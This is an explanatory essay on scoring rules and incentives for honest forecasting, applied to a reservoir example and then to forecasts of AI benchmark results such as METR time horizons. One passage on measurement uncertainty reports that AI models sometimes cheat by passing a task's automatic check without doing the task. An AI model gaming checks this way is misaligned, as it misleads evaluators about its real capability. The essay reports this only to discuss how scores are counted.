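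Palley and Soll found potential benefits in four empirical studies. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, later variants brought further mild improvements, and one from 2024 beat three earlier methods on 8 of 12 datasets. *Eliminating Public Knowledge Biases in Small Group Predictions* corrects for public information by asking participants directly what information is public. In its experiments, this correction performed well compared with a market, but less well than it would have with the true public information.

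### Payment for improvement

Instead of repairing the average afterwards, the authority can stop paying for copies. Let r be the climatologist's published figure, x the manager's report and y the outcome. She receives

L(r, y) − L(x, y),

the amount by which her report improves on his. If she copies him, she gets exactly zero whatever the gauge shows.

Because r is already fixed when she reports, she can't affect L(r, y), so the payment remains strictly proper. At the new gauge without records, where she has evidence for 54 and he publishes 62, her honest report is 60.4 and her expected payment under squared error is (62 − 60.4)² = 2.56. Her expected payment averaged over the figures he might publish is 5.

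The payment can be negative. If the gauge shows 65, her forecast of 60.4 costs her 12.16, so the authority has to give managers a starting balance or collect from those who do worse than the climatologist. A manager who doubts her own evidence can always get a payment of zero by copying the climatologist's forecast.

To compare a forecaster with a reference, we have to subtract the reference's score from hers. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) considers a forecaster whose score for a yes-or-no event is multiplied by another person's reported probability. If that person always reports 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the forecaster gets nothing unless it happens, so she should report 1 whatever she believes. Subtracting a well-informed person's score doesn't create this problem. But subtracting the others' average loss,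 as the relative Brier score does, rewards people for submitting the average forecast. Subtracting the loss *of* the average forecast would instead give them a score of zero for submitting it.

### Market scoring rules

If the authority pays ten managers for improving on the same r, it may pay ten times for the same discovery. The economist Robin Hanson's market scoring rules avoid this by paying each forecaster for improving on the last report. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Pari-Mutuel Information Market Design* (2009) explains that anyone may change the current estimate by agreeing to pay the score of the old estimate and receive the score of the new one.

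Suppose the authority's starting estimate is 54, the first manager moves it to 58, the second leaves it there and the third moves it to 62. The gauge then shows 64. The squared losses of the four estimates are 100, 36, 36 and 4, so the managers receive 64, 0 and 32. The total, 96, is the first loss minus the last. However many managers take part, the authority never pays more than the loss of its starting estimate.

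Most such markets deal in probabilities, but *Designing Informative Securities* (2012) uses the same rules for expected values of quantities. For a yes-or-no event, a market can also hide the scoring rule behind shares that pay £1 if their side wins. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) gives the price of a Yes share in Hanson's logarithmic version as

e^(ηq) / (e^(ηq) + e^(ηs)),

where q and s are the numbers of Yes and No shares outstanding, and η sets how fast the price moves. A trader who moves the price from p to p′ makes a profit of log(p′/p)/η if the answer is Yes. With η = 0.01, moving the price from 0.5 to 0.6 earns £18.23 if the answer is Yes and loses £22.31 if it is No. Someone who believes 0.6 expects to gain about £2 and should stop there.

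A forecaster who reports once, or who thinks only about the current round, does best by reporting honestly. One who can report again may do better by waiting or by misleading the others. Suppose the amount of water that reaches the reservoir is the number of storms (1 or 3) times the water each storm brings (1 or 3 units). All four combinations are equally likely, so the starting estimate is 4. Ana knows the number of storms and Ben knows the water per storm. Ana reports, then Ben, then Ana again, and they are paid according to squared error.

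| Ana's first report | Expected payment for it | Expected payment for her second report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (2 for one storm, 6 for three) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| None, leaving the estimate at 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| False (6 for one storm, 2 for three) | −12 | 20 | 8 |

If she is honest, Ben combines her information with his and reports the exact answer, which leaves her nothing to correct. If she waits, he reveals the water per storm and she completes the calculation. If she lies and he believes her, she loses 12 on her bad report and then gains 20 by correcting his. Ben would soon stop believing her, so the last row overstates what she can gain by lying to someone who expects it. *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets* (2012) describes the same trade-off between the loss from a bluff and the later gain.

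Whether misleading others is profitable depends on how the forecasters' information is related. *The Structure of Signals* (2012), drawing on 2010 work by Chen and colleagues, reports that bluffing can be profitable when the pieces of information are independent, as Ana's and Ben's are. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) reports that honest reporting is an equilibrium, even for traders who look ahead, when the pieces are independent *given the outcome*, as with two noisy measurements of the same thing. An authority that cannot tell which case applies can let each manager report only once, in an order it chooses.

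### Contests

Many forecasting competitions reward only the best score. Copying the favourite is then a poor strategy because it earns a tie at best, but forecasters also have an incentive to report dishonestly. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of two forecasters who believe that an event has a probability of 0.8 and 0.9, respectively. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a probability of 0.2. If she instead reports slightly more than 0.9, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has a probability of 0.8.

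The same problem arises with quantities. Suppose three people all know that X is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If all report the mean, 0.5, each wins with probability 1/3. If one reports slightly less, she wins whenever X is below her report, so her chance of winning is nearly 1/2. In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe a similar case in which good forecasters cluster near the true mean while the outcome usually lands far from it. A forecaster who reports a value just beyond one edge of the cluster also wins nearly half the time, however many rivals she has.

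In 2007, Lichtendahl and Winkler analysed a contest between two forecasters and found that people who care about their rank typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe. The winner of a 2017 competition to predict American college basketball games said he had modelled his rivals' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

A forecaster who is far ahead has the opposite incentive. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) models a contest in which one contestant knows the probabilities of many independent events and the others know nothing and say 50%. Suppose there are nine events and she is 90% sure of the outcome of each. If she says 90%, she beats the others only when she is right about at least seven. If she says 70%, six are enough, and her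 chance of winning rises from 94.7% to 99.2%, although her expected squared error per event rises from 0.09 to 0.13. Monroe and colleagues prove that in such a model this hedging does not disappear as the number of events grows, contrary to what many organisers assume. They also show that two contestants will be roughly honest if each thinks they have a chance of winning and is uncertain enough about the other.

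### Exaggeration and herding

Contests that distort individual reports can improve their average. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Lichtendahl and co-authors that, when forecasters have both public and private information, a simple average of strategic contest reports is more accurate than that of honest ones. This could happen with the ten managers in the valley because a manager who wants to stand out gives less weight to the shared records and more to her own evidence.

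Concern for reputation can have the opposite effect, because a manager may fear being wrong alone more than being wrong with others. Suppose her penalty is the squared error plus the squared distance between her report and 50 cm, the value everyone knows the records suggest. Her best report is then halfway between her honest estimate and 50 cm, so her own evidence gets a weight of 1/4 instead of 1/2.

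| Weight on own evidence | One manager's expected squared error | Expected squared error of the average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (stays near the records) | 62.5 | 56.9 |
| 0.50 (honest) | 50.0 | 27.5 |
| 0.75 (exaggerates) | 62.5 | 11.9 |
| 0.91 (best for the average) | 83.5 | 9.1 |

Herding and exaggeration worsen individual scores equally, but herding doubles the error of the average, while exaggeration more than halves it. This is a weak argument for contests, because nothing guarantees that contestants will exaggerate by a useful amount. Witkowski and colleagues point out that the best methods of combining forecasts consistently beat simple averages in practice, and that those methods can use honest reports.

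### Contests that keep forecasters honest

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without any randomness can always make honesty the only best policy. Their alternative, the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism (ELF), awards the prize by lottery. With n forecasters and a strictly proper loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1, forecaster i wins with probability

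1/n + (1/n) × (average loss of the others − loss of i).

These probabilities are never negative and add up to 1. A forecaster can affect her own chance only through her own loss, so she maximises it by reporting honestly, whatever the others do and even if their reports contain information she lacks. Attitudes to risk don't matter either, because there is only one prize and everybody wants the best chance of winning it. When there are several events, the organiser averages each forecaster's winning probabilities across them.

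ELF gives the most accurate forecaster the best chance of winning the prize, but often by only a small margin. Suppose three managers report 60.4, 54 and 54 cm, the gauge shows 62 cm, and the authority scales squared error using a range of 40 to 90 cm. The first manager's chance of winning is 34.2%, and the others have 32.9% each. No forecaster's chance can exceed 2/n. For one event and two forecasters, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no honest mechanism can do better.

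A second version, for many independent events, holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The probability that the best forecaster wins approaches 1 as the number of events grows. This version guarantees honesty only if forecasters think that information about one event is irrelevant to the others, which would be doubtful for ten gauges in the same river basin.

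Neither version discourages copying, since a manager who copies the climatologist has exactly his chance of winning.

Srinivasan and colleagues report that ELF needs on the order of n log n events to identify the best of n forecasters, while an ordinary contest with honest entrants needs on the order of log n. They know of no important competition that has used ELF. Their own method, which has no lottery, scores each forecaster against a combination of the other forecasters' predictions, fitted to the outcomes, because a single outcome is a noisy guide to who was right. On real forecasting data, it predicted later performance better than the ordinary method did, but they don't directly prove that it makes honesty optimal. It also seems a poor choice where many people copy, since the copied number could dominate the combination and the copiers would then score well.

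### Paying for research

Copying is free, but research takes time and money. If the authority pays a fixed rate per unit of reduction in loss, a manager gains from research only when the rate times the expected reduction exceeds the cost of the research. At the new gauge, adding her own evidence to the climatologist's figure lowers her expected squared loss from 25 to 20, so at £10 a unit she can expect to earn £50 from it. If the evidence would cost £80 to collect, she should copy.

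Suppose ten managers could each collect independent evidence of that quality for £20. If the authority pays each for improving on the climatologist's figure, all ten will collect evidence, and the authority expects to pay £500 in total. Even if it combines their evidence perfectly, the expected loss falls only from 25 to 7.1, which is worth £179 at the same rate of £10 a unit. Under a market scoring rule, the first manager expects £50, the second £33 and the third £24. The fourth would expect only £18, which is less than her evidence would cost, so she doesn't collect it. If a unit of accuracy is worth £10 to the authority, three is also the right number of managers to collect evidence.

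The choice of loss also affects how much research forecasters do for a given budget. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) studies forecasters who report a mean and choose whether to do research. Scores must lie between 0 and 1, and the aim is to maximize how much research raises the expected score. The best rule is V-shaped. The report affects the score only through which side of the prior mean it falls on, so the rule amounts to a threshold loss at that point.

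Suppose the quantity is the share of the reservoir that will be full in a year. The prior mean is 0.5, and research will move a manager's expectation to 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. Under squared error, research improves her expected score by the variance of her new expectation, 0.01. Under the V-shaped rule, the improvement is 0.1, ten times as much. An authority with a limited budget could therefore use the V-shaped rule to persuade her to do research that is much more expensive.

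An obvious drawback of the V-shaped rule is that it gives 0.51 and 0.9 the same score. Li and colleagues note that mixing in a tiny amount of a strictly proper rule restores strictness with almost no loss, but such a small incentive may not make anyone careful about the exact number. The rule also requires the authority to know the prior mean. If the authority doesn't know it, squared error is within a constant factor of the best available rule in the worst case, though that factor could be as large as 32.

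Li and colleagues find that when a manager forecasts several gauges, adding up her separate scores can waste most of the incentive to do research. They propose a rule that lets her choose, after her research, the one gauge on which she will be scored. This rule suits cases where her research might turn up something useful about only one gauge and she doesn't know beforehand which one.

In work that forms a chapter of *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Eric Neyman, Georgy Noarov and Matt Weinberg consider an expert who can continue her research indefinitely. She must forecast tomorrow's toss of a biased coin. At first she thinks every bias is equally likely, and today she can flip the coin as often as she likes at a fixed cost per flip. She stops when another flip would raise her expected score by less than it costs. In *Will it Rain Tomorrow?* (2020), Noarov compares the flips to runs of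 a weather simulation.

After n flips, the expected gain from one more is roughly proportional to 1/n². Under squared error, if the payment rate is £100 per unit of loss and each flip costs 1p, she will flip a fair coin about 50 times and a coin that lands heads 10% of the time about 30 times. Her typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of flips, and the number of flips grows only with the square root of the payment rate. The authority must therefore pay sixteen times as much per unit of loss to halve her error.

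To compare rules, the three scale each one so that an expert who knows the coin's bias earns 1 on average and one who says 50% without flipping earns 0. If the authority cares about the expert's average absolute or squared error, a rule that charges √((1 − x)/x) when the expert gave the actual outcome a probability of x is close to the best. The logarithmic score is nearly optimal if the authority cares about the fourth power of the error, and scoring by squared error is nearly optimal if it cares about the sixteenth. So the less the authority minds rare large errors relative to common small ones, the more harshly it should punish an expert who gave the actual outcome a very low probability. These results cover only yes-or-no events, and the theorems hold in the limit of very cheap flips, though in simulations they also seem to be a good guide at ordinary costs.

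### Collecting reports before disclosure

The authority can also prevent copying by collecting sealed reports from the managers before the climatologist publishes. In the example of five managers, this keeps the variance of the average at 0.2v. It does not correct for evidence that the managers already share, so the authority may still need to ask each manager what the others will report.

Sealed reports also change the reward for research. Suppose a manager in the valley has only the records, which give her an expected squared loss of 100, and a study of her own would reduce it to 50. At £10 a unit, the study is worth £500. Now suppose the climatologist has already published a figure based on the records and his own, more precise evidence. She can copy it for an expected loss of 20, and her study would lower that only to 16.7, so the study is worth £33. If it costs £80, she will do it only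 if she has to report before seeing his figure.

That doesn't always justify sealed reports. If the authority eventually gets the climatologist's figure, the study improves the authority's final estimate by the same 3.3 units, and the authority has induced her to spend £80 on something worth £33. The study makes more sense if the climatologist might be badly wrong, or if the authority wants to learn which managers can forecast without him.

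An authority that wants both separate opinions and final estimates can take a sealed report from each manager, disclose the climatologist's figure and then ask for a second report. If it pays for the second report's improvement on the average of the sealed reports, each manager can gain by first making that average less accurate, as Ana did with her false report about the storms. Paying for improvement on the climatologist's figure avoids this, provided he hasn't seen the sealed reports.

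## Forecasts of measured AI performance

The outcome of a forecast about AI performance usually comes from a test that somebody designed, and the designers may change the test before the forecast comes due. People may then disagree about the outcome, whereas everybody who reads a rain gauge gets the same figure. The results about scoring and deference still apply, but only once the forecasters and the people grading them agree on which number to use as the outcome.

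Many of these forecasts concern time horizons, which the nonprofit research group METR estimates for AI models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays skilled professionals to complete software tasks and defines each task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve that gives the model's probability of success at each task length. A model's 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives an 80% probability of success. A three-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person three hours, which the model usually finishes much sooner.

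### Medians, distributions and prices

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Superforecasters are people whom the company Good Judgment selected for accuracy in forecasting world events. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

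The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the eighth survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms top professionals at almost all non-physical work, and the median expert gave an 80% chance that it would arrive before 2100. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the experts' median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These years are quantiles, so the loss with unequal penalties for high and low reports would suit them. The Institute's summary doesn't mention any scoring rule. Panelists who don't know how they will be scored have no particular reason to report a median instead of a mean.

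The AGI question is whether more than half of the panelists will *agree* that AGI exists, so a panelist who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks her colleagues will take ten years to agree should answer 2050. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute revised an earlier report after readers found an error in how it had presented a question of this kind.

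Metaculus asks for a whole distribution and grades it with a logarithmic score. One version of the score subtracts the other forecasters' average score. Because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, a forecaster who submits the others' average distribution can't score below zero, as with the relative Brier score.

Traders in prediction markets bet on outcomes rather than stating a mean or a median. In Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*, they can bet on whether the longest 50% horizon will exceed each of 18 thresholds, from 6 to 50 hours. At one point, traders put the chance of exceeding 20 hours at 53% and 21 hours at 45%, so their median was about 20.4 hours. The mean is the area under the curve that plots the chance of exceeding each number of hours. Joining the market's probabilities with straight lines gives an area of 23.6 hours up to the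 50-hour threshold. Traders also gave a 5% chance of exceeding 50 hours, but the prices don't show by how much. If the horizon averaged 100 hours in those cases, the mean would be 26.1 hours.

Individual forecasters often publish a few quantiles at the start of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes her January forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. If the outcome were 60 hours, the quantile losses would be 0.2 × 45 = 9 for her 20th percentile, 0.5 × 36 = 18 for her median and 0.8 × 20 = 16 for her 80th percentile.

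### The longest task at 80% reliability

The panel also forecast the longest 80% horizon that any AI model would achieve on METR's benchmark by the end of 2026. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The best model had reached 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, three days before it closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, with an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours.

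A simple trend gives almost the same forecast as the experts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on the method, reports that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though growth may have sped up in 2024. METR says 80% horizons follow a very similar trend. Starting from 1.5 hours on April 20, doubling every seven months gives 3.4 hours on December 31, and doubling every four months gives 6.4 hours. Starting from 3.1 hours on May 8, the seven-month rate gives 6.7 hours and the four-month rate gives 12 hours.

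The value for Mythos Preview may have changed since then. Naam's critical essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) puts the model's 80% horizon at 4 hours, without explaining the difference from 3 hours and 6 minutes. On the same day, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), a new assessment by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the assessment adds much longer and more open-ended tasks to the suite. New tasks can shift the estimate for an old model, but Naam may just have rounded a point on a chart.

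The final answer also depends on which models METR measures in time. METR warns readers not to treat its list as complete, and in the summer the list had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Naam mentions a rule of thumb for predicting horizons from scores on a general index of AI capability. By his figures, the rule gives OpenAI's models a horizon of almost nine hours at 80% reliability. A forecaster who accepts that estimate should still report less than nine hours if she doubts that METR will publish a measurement by December 31.

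Suppose three people report 3.4, 6.7 and 12 hours. The table shows their losses for three hypothetical outcomes, with natural logarithms.

| Report (hours) | Squared error in hours: outcome 3.1 | Outcome 7 | Outcome 16 | Squared error in log hours: outcome 3.1 | Outcome 7 | Outcome 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 0.09 | 12.96 | 158.76 | 0.009 | 0.521 | 2.399 |
| 6.7 | 12.96 | 0.09 | 86.49 | 0.594 | 0.002 | 0.758 |
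| 12 | 79.21 | 25.00 | 16.00 | 1.832 | 0.291 | 0.083 |

If the outcome is 7 hours, a report of 3.4 hours is closer to it than a report of 12 when error is measured in hours, but further from it in log hours. The scale also changes the forecaster's best report under squared error. If she gives the three outcomes probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, her best report is 7.6 hours when error is measured in hours and 6.5 hours when it is measured in log hours. Her median is 7 hours on either scale.

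Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tests whether log hours are the natural scale for horizons, as a logarithmic chart may suggest by giving every doubling the same distance. Using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, he allows a nonlinear relation between the log of a task's length and its difficulty for AI, and finds that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. When tested on results left out of the fit, his estimates did better under a set of proper scoring rules.

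*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmark scores may show only which model is better, not by how much. Someone who accepts this has a reason to ask for medians or to score whole distributions with the logarithmic score, because neither the best median nor the differences between logarithmic scores depend on the scale. A mean in hours still makes sense for someone who cares about the hours themselves, for example because they pay staff by the hour.

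### A panel median is not an expectation

The experts' 3.4 hours is the median of their individual answers. For example, if three experts have medians of 2.5, 3.4 and 8 hours and means of 3, 4.5 and 12 hours, the median of their medians is 3.4 hours, while the average of their means is 6.5. If the most optimistic expert changed her median from 8 hours to 80, the panel median would still be 3.4.

The gap between the median and mean of one person's forecast can be large too. Suppose an expert has a median of 3.4 hours and gives a 10% chance to more than 8. If her belief is a bell curve on the log scale, her mean is about 4.2 hours. Even if she is honest and well calibrated, a forecaster who agrees with her completely would have to submit 4.2 rather than 3.4 under squared error.

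The theorem on delegating doesn't require R to be anybody's expectation, so a forecaster may ask whether she totally trusts the panel median. She should first check the survey's dates, because most of it took place before May 8, and copying 3.4 hours in June would ignore the most important evidence about the question.

### When the measurement is uncertain

METR put Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at "at least 16 hours" and warns that its tasks can't give reliable values above that. A year earlier, Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* (2025) covered the longest 50% horizon of any model released by the end of August 2026. At one point it had 19% on 16 to 24 hours and 11% on 24 hours or more. If the horizon is known only to be at least 16 hours, nobody can tell which of these two brackets is right. Under the logarithmic score, the forecast's penalty is 1.66 if the lower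 bracket is right and 2.21 if the upper one is. A single top bracket of "16 hours or more" would have had 30% and a penalty of 1.20, and knowing that the horizon is at least 16 hours would have been enough to score it.

For a numerical question, the equivalent remedy is to cap the outcome at 16 hours. Suppose a forecaster thinks 4, 6 and 20 hours are equally likely. Her mean is 10, but her best report for the capped question is 8.7, the mean of 4, 6 and 16. For a question that asks for a whole distribution, using the CRPS with no weight on thresholds above 16 hours has the same effect.

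Cancelling the question when the measurement fails is worse. If the organiser cancels whenever the outcome is above 16 hours, the same forecaster faces a penalty only when the outcome is 4 or 6 hours, so her best report is 5. The organiser would then be rewarding her for reporting half of what she expects. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* has a clause that allows it to resolve as "N/A" if it becomes ambiguous. Such a clause is harmless only if the chance of cancellation doesn't depend on the outcome, but long horizons are the ones that METR finds hard to measure.

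Another problem is that models sometimes cheat by passing a task's automatic check without doing the task. METR looks for such runs and has people review them, but a model's measured horizon still depends on how those runs are counted. In June 2026, METR gave three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for this reason. Suppose a model attempts two-hour tasks 100 times, solves 70, fails 15 and cheats on 15. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as failure, 85% if it counts as success and 82% if METR leaves those runs out. Its 80% horizon is therefore below two hours if cheating counts as failure and above two hours otherwise. A question should specify the counting method in advance, or specify METR's headline figure and accept whichever method METR chooses.

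The software around a model can matter even more. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. A forecast of 70% would have a squared error of 53 on the lower score and 894 on the higher one. A forecast of 90% would have errors of 745 and 98. For a forecaster who knows both scores but thinks the organiser is equally likely to use either, the best report is their average, 81.3%. Naming the software in the question removes this uncertainty.

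Sometimes the test contains mistakes. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems. The new version addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and the hardest tier now has 43 problems instead of 50. If ten of the original 50 had been filed with wrong answers, a model that solved every problem would have scored 80% before the correction and 100% after it. An organiser can use the version available on the day the question opens, which risks grading people against known errors, or can ask for a separate forecast of the score on any later version. METR's tracker also changed in March 2026, when the group corrected a statistical mistake.

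Even a fixed version leaves random error. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy". Under squared error, noise with a mean of zero doesn't distort incentives, because it adds the same expected amount to every report's loss. But an error that is as likely to double a figure as to halve it raises the average figure in hours. If the errors were normally distributed on the log scale, with a 95% interval as wide as Cotra's, the average measurement would be about 23% too high.

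Asking for the *longest* horizon makes this worse. Suppose two models both have a true horizon of 12 hours, and METR measures each with an independent error of that size. The higher of the two measurements would typically be about 17 hours. To score well, a forecaster should therefore predict a longer horizon than she thinks the best model truly has.

These remedies don't make a benchmark measure what readers may want to know. Naam calculates from company data that AI completes real research tasks with 80% reliability when they take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure adjusts for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) stresses the need to define which tasks a horizon covers. A forecast of a three-hour time horizon on METR's suite could be exactly right and still mislead someone deciding how many researchers to hire.

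### The record so far

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters predicted how well AI would do by June 2025 on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (many academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that the experts had given probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, respectively, to the results that models achieved. The superforecasters had underestimated progress more than the experts had.

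Each percentage is the chance the experts gave to a result at least as high as the one observed. For a calibrated forecaster of a continuous quantity, such percentages are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, with an average of 50. The experts' average was 30. A calibrated forecaster would average 30 or lower about 12% of the time if the three results were independent, and about 30% of the time if one common cause determined all three. This test is better than counting the results as three events that happened although the experts thought them unlikely, because the Institute could define those events only after seeing the results, so they were bound to have happened.

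More recent forecasts, mostly by other people, include a clear error in the opposite direction. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, implied an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of that year, according to a comment on tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. The following April, the best model's 80% horizon was still only 1.5 hours. Another comment there says the scenario required a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, by the end of August 2025, when the best score was 75%.

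| Forecast | Quantity | Forecast value | Measured value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on the panel | 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | at least 3.1 by May |
| Superforecasters on the panel | 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 3.5 hours | at least 3.1 by May |
| Seven-month trend from GPT-5 | 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 2.2 hours | at least 3.1 by May |
| Cotra | 50% horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | at least 16 by May |
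| *AI 2027* | 80% horizon, end of 2025 | 4 hours | at most 1.5 |

The trend in the third row starts from GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025. METR has changed its tasks since then, so the comparison is rough, but the forecast was already too low with almost eight months to go. The panel and Cotra could still be right, although by March she already thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative. A four-month doubling time would have taken GPT-5's 25 minutes to about two hours by May, which is also too low. So extrapolation wasn't clearly better than the experts' forecasts, and its accuracy depended on which past period was used to set the trend.

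AI also exceeded other forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the panel's fourth survey. In that survey, the forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of hard programming problems, was 14%, but a model scored 33%. In a separate study of epidemics, the Institute asked biosecurity experts when AI would cross a critical threshold. Most said not before 2030, but AI had already crossed it in early 2025.

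Some insiders were less surprised. In an informal poll that a trader posted under the August market, METR staff gave an average probability of 68% that the 50% horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% that it would pass 32 hours. The poll had only about a dozen respondents, but their answers fit the measurements so far, which suggests that whether experts' forecasts were too low depends a good deal on which experts one asks.

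### What the record says about deferring

A forecaster doesn't totally trust the experts if she expects outcomes to keep exceeding their low estimates on average, because that violates the upper bound that total trust requires.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the panel is equally likely to estimate 3 or 5 hours, and that the outcome will average 1.5 times the panel's estimate. She expects 4.5 hours after hearing 3, so trust fails at a threshold of 3. Before the panel reports, her own estimate is 6. Compared with the best adjusted report, her own estimate adds 2.25 to her expected squared loss and the panel's adds 4.25, so she shouldn't delegate.

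Now suppose that the panel will say either 2 or 10, and that she still expects one and a half times its figure. Trust fails in the same way. But her own estimate of 9 now adds 36, against 13 for the panel's, so delegating is much better than ignoring the panel, even though she expects its figures to be too low. So even if the record shows that experts tend to be too low, a forecaster may not have done better alone.

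Once she has seen the number, she can do better than either by multiplying it by 1.5. If 1.5 is the right multiplier, any multiplier between 1 and 2 beats copying under squared error. So a small upward adjustment is fairly safe for a forecaster who is confident that the experts are too low, even if she has little idea by how much. But if the right multiplier is 1, any adjustment makes her report worse.

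A forecaster can tell that copying the panel's forecast on the 80% horizon question is a mistake without knowing the panel's track record. The outcome can't fall below 3.1 hours unless METR revises its estimate, so a forecaster who copied the panel's 3.4 hours in the summer of 2026 would be predicting almost no progress for the rest of the year. The case for adjusting the panel's other forecasts is weaker because it assumes the experts will repeat their past errors.

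### One trend behind many questions

A defender of the experts can reply that the record contains far fewer independent tests than forecasts. If AI progress as a whole was faster than expected in a given period, almost every benchmark forecast for that period will be too low, so twenty such forecasts are hardly better evidence of the experts' skill than one.

How much this matters depends on the correlation between errors. If n errors have the same variance and every pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is as informative as that of

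n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors. For twenty questions with a correlation of 0.5, this is 1.9. Even a correlation of 0.2 reduces them to 4.2, and adding more questions of the same kind can never raise the number above 1/ρ, which is 5 in that case.

Different measures of AI performance are probably highly correlated. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers domains beyond software, including self-driving and everyday computer use, and reports similar exponential trends at different levels. Naam also describes a rule of thumb that every five points on the capability index go with a doubling of the 80% horizon, which suggests that questions about the index and questions about horizons are largely about the same thing.

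Forecasters also revise their forecasts in the same direction at around the same time. In *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*, every forecaster who updated between January and April 2026 moved their forecast of AGI earlier, whereas only one had done so during 2025. Their errors therefore don't cancel out as independent errors would.

A change inside the AI companies could affect all the forecasts at once. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR investigated AI research at Anthropic and found that the company's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI itself. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration and that the researcher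 Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anyone who missed the acceleration would have forecast too low a figure for many benchmarks.

Some kinds of AI performance have not kept pace with the rest. In METR's November assessment, AI models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff didn't judge any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Forecasts about such tasks would add more independent evidence than forecasts about another programming benchmark, but they are harder to resolve because people must judge the results.

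Correlated errors weaken the evidence that the experts are biased, but they aren't evidence that the experts are calibrated. A forecaster who has her own reasons to expect fast progress can still adjust the experts' forecasts upwards, but she shouldn't claim that twenty benchmarks have confirmed her view.

Testing the experts properly will take years, because a new year brings more independent evidence than a new benchmark. Suppose outcomes are typically one and a half times the experts' estimates, and the error shared by a year's forecasts has a standard deviation of 0.5 in natural logarithms. The average error would then take about six years to reach twice its standard error. In that time, fast progress could change the size of the bias, and the experts may correct it.

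The last two years show that a shorter record can be unreliable. In 2025, progress was slower than *AI 2027* had forecast, and several forecasters moved their AGI dates back. Someone who had concluded that AI forecasts tend to be too high, and so cut the panel's 3.4 hours by a quarter, would have reported 2.6 hours for the end of 2026. Mythos Preview had already passed that figure by May.
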